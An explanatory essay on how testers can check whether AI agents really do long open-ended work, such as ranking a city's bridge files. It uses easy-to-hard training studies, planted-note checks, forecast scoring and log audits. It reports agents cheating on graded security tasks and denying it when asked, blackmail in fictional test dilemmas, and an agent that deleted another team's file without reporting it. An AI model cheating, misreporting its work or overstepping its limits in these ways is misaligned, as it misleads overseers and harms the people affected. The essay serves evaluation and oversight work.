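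Agents can write notes during long tasks, so it isn't obvious why their performance on those tasks should be related to counting without notes. Dai and Fan suggest that at every step an agent has to reread its notes and combine them in a single pass, so the amount it can hold without writing may limit how much of its notes it can use. Varying the length of the notes would test this.

Even a firm correlation would be of limited use to the city. METR can score the tasks it uses to measure its time horizon, so the correlation connects one kind of checkable task with another. It also compares how much different models can do, and a model could score high on both kinds of task and still skim the bridge files.

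### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers had earlier asked a similar question about training: can a model learn to solve hard problems if people can reliably label only easy ones? *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and the researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, including by school grade.

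Results from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) were less encouraging. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters did worse when its training problems were either easier or harder than the test problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found only limited transfer in either direction. It cites earlier evidence that reward models can learn from easy problems to judge harder ones, even where models that write answers do not improve. A reward model trained on checked arithmetic might therefore be useful on somewhat harder work.

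The researchers could measure all this only because their hard questions had known answers. They checked whether the models' answers were correct, but not how the models reached them.

### From mathematics to open-ended answers

Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) tested whether training carries over to tasks that have no answer key. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy worked on competition mathematics, and a program rewarded it for correct answers. Another responded to open-ended chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its responses. The researchers measured the quality of open-ended responses with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares each response with a reference model's and picks the better one.

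| Model | Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Trained on mathematics, with answers checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Trained on chat requests, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics problems with checked answers made the model's open-ended responses much better, even though it had not practiced open-ended tasks. The gain then leveled off. A model of the same size, which other researchers had trained on checked questions from many subjects with 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3%. Conversely, the copy trained on chat solved almost as many mathematics problems as the copy trained on mathematics.

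Other studies give reasons to expect transfer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, which is very good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks than models trained to imitate example solutions, which often got worse at those tasks. A natural explanation is that habits such as splitting up a problem and checking a result are useful in almost any task, so training that strengthens them on one kind of task also helps with others.

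That may well be true, but these scores can't show it. A judge comparing two responses sees only their text, so an assessment based on ten skimmed files could win.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

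If the gap is real, scores on checkable tasks will overstate how well a model does on other tasks. But a rejected paper doesn't show that the agent skipped steps. It may have carried out every step of a poor research plan. In that case, it would be correct to infer from the probe that the agent worked step by step, but this wouldn't help in judging the paper.

### Training on the test

A developer whose model fails a test can train it on similar problems until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how such training affects behavior outside the test. The paper is about ethics, so it is only an analogy for counting. Its test put an AI in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail.

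The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, and its rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples reasoned about its values more often, the rate fell to about 3%. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

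A quite different set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, worked better. The model improved as much on the test with 3 million tokens of these conversations as with 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and it also did better on a broader assessment.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training a model to add receipts line by line could cause the same problem. The model would pass the receipt test, but passing would no longer be evidence of how it reads bridge files.

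### Checks inside the long task

A tester can rely less on transfer by putting checkable parts into the long task itself. For example, the tester could add notes about changed load limits deep inside some of the bridge files and ask for an assessment that lists every changed limit. If the model's chance of reading each file is independent of the others, the chances multiply, as they did for records in a long text. With five notes, a model that reads 40% of the files finds them all only about 1% of the time. A model that reads 90% of the files finds all five 59% of the time, so the tester would need 29 notes to have a 95% chance of catching it skipping files. The notes should also be worded differently from one another, so that an agent can't find them all with one keyword search.

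The notes show whether the model read the files, but not whether it used them to rank the bridges. To test that, the tester can prepare two sets of files that differ only in the width of a crack in one bridge near the middle of the ranking, which is 2 millimeters in one set and 20 in the other. The wider crack should make the bridge more urgent, even if nobody knows the right ranking. If the bridge's average position over many runs is the same in both sets, the model probably isn't using the measurement.

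Even so, a model could find every note, respond correctly to the crack and still rank the other 59 bridges by age.

### Answers that arrive later

Some hard questions have answers that nobody knows yet. The tester could ask the model how likely each bridge is to need emergency repairs within a year, then wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

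(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the repair was needed and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one bridge in ten needs emergency repairs. A model that opens no files and answers 10% for every bridge scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which looks like a small error even though the model did no work. The tester should therefore also ask the same model for forecasts without the files and measure how much the files improve its score. This comparison is similar to using a no-step baseline. With 60 bridges, only about six would need emergency repairs, so luck could hide a real improvement or create a false one. The tester would need data from several cities or several years.

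Using past events would avoid the wait, but the model's training data may include the outcomes, which it could then recall. Even with new events, the tester would have to vary the files to learn what a good forecast was based on.

### Claims that a log can confirm

An agent usually describes what it did, for example that it read all 60 files and recalculated every load. The software that runs the agent can log each file it opens and each program it runs, so a tester can check this claim without judging the ranking. If the log shows that the agent opened only 41 of the files, the claim is false.

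Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Logs can also show that a model passed a task by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 traces from 22 models on security tasks that a program could score. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so the rate of real solutions was only 26.1%. Stricter instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating considerably but didn't end it.

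Somebody still has to recognize cheating in the log. NIST, the US standards agency, searched the logs of earlier agent tests with an automated tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but it cautions that the tool may have missed some. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents did more than they were supposed to, including 25 that also involved deception. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is somewhat reassuring, but cases in which an agent did erase the evidence might never have been collected.

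A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it used the contents. The planted notes and the altered crack can help show whether it did, so it is worth combining them with the log.

### How often agents cut corners

The security startup Gray Swan directly measures how often agents cheat by taking improper shortcuts on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

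In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect, so the rates cover more than skipped steps.

These figures are more relevant to the city than a counting score, because they show what an agent does when a shortcut is available. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

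Drawing conclusions about more important work from these scenarios also assumes that behavior transfers. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes cases. Vaid found that cheating carries over between tasks. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

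A low cheating rate is harder to generalize to other work than a high one. Gray Swan could count cheating only in scenarios where it knew how to recognize cheating, and an agent may have learned in training to avoid the kinds that get caught. If an agent leaves 19 bridge files unopened, its assessment may look no different, and the city will find out only if someone checks the log.
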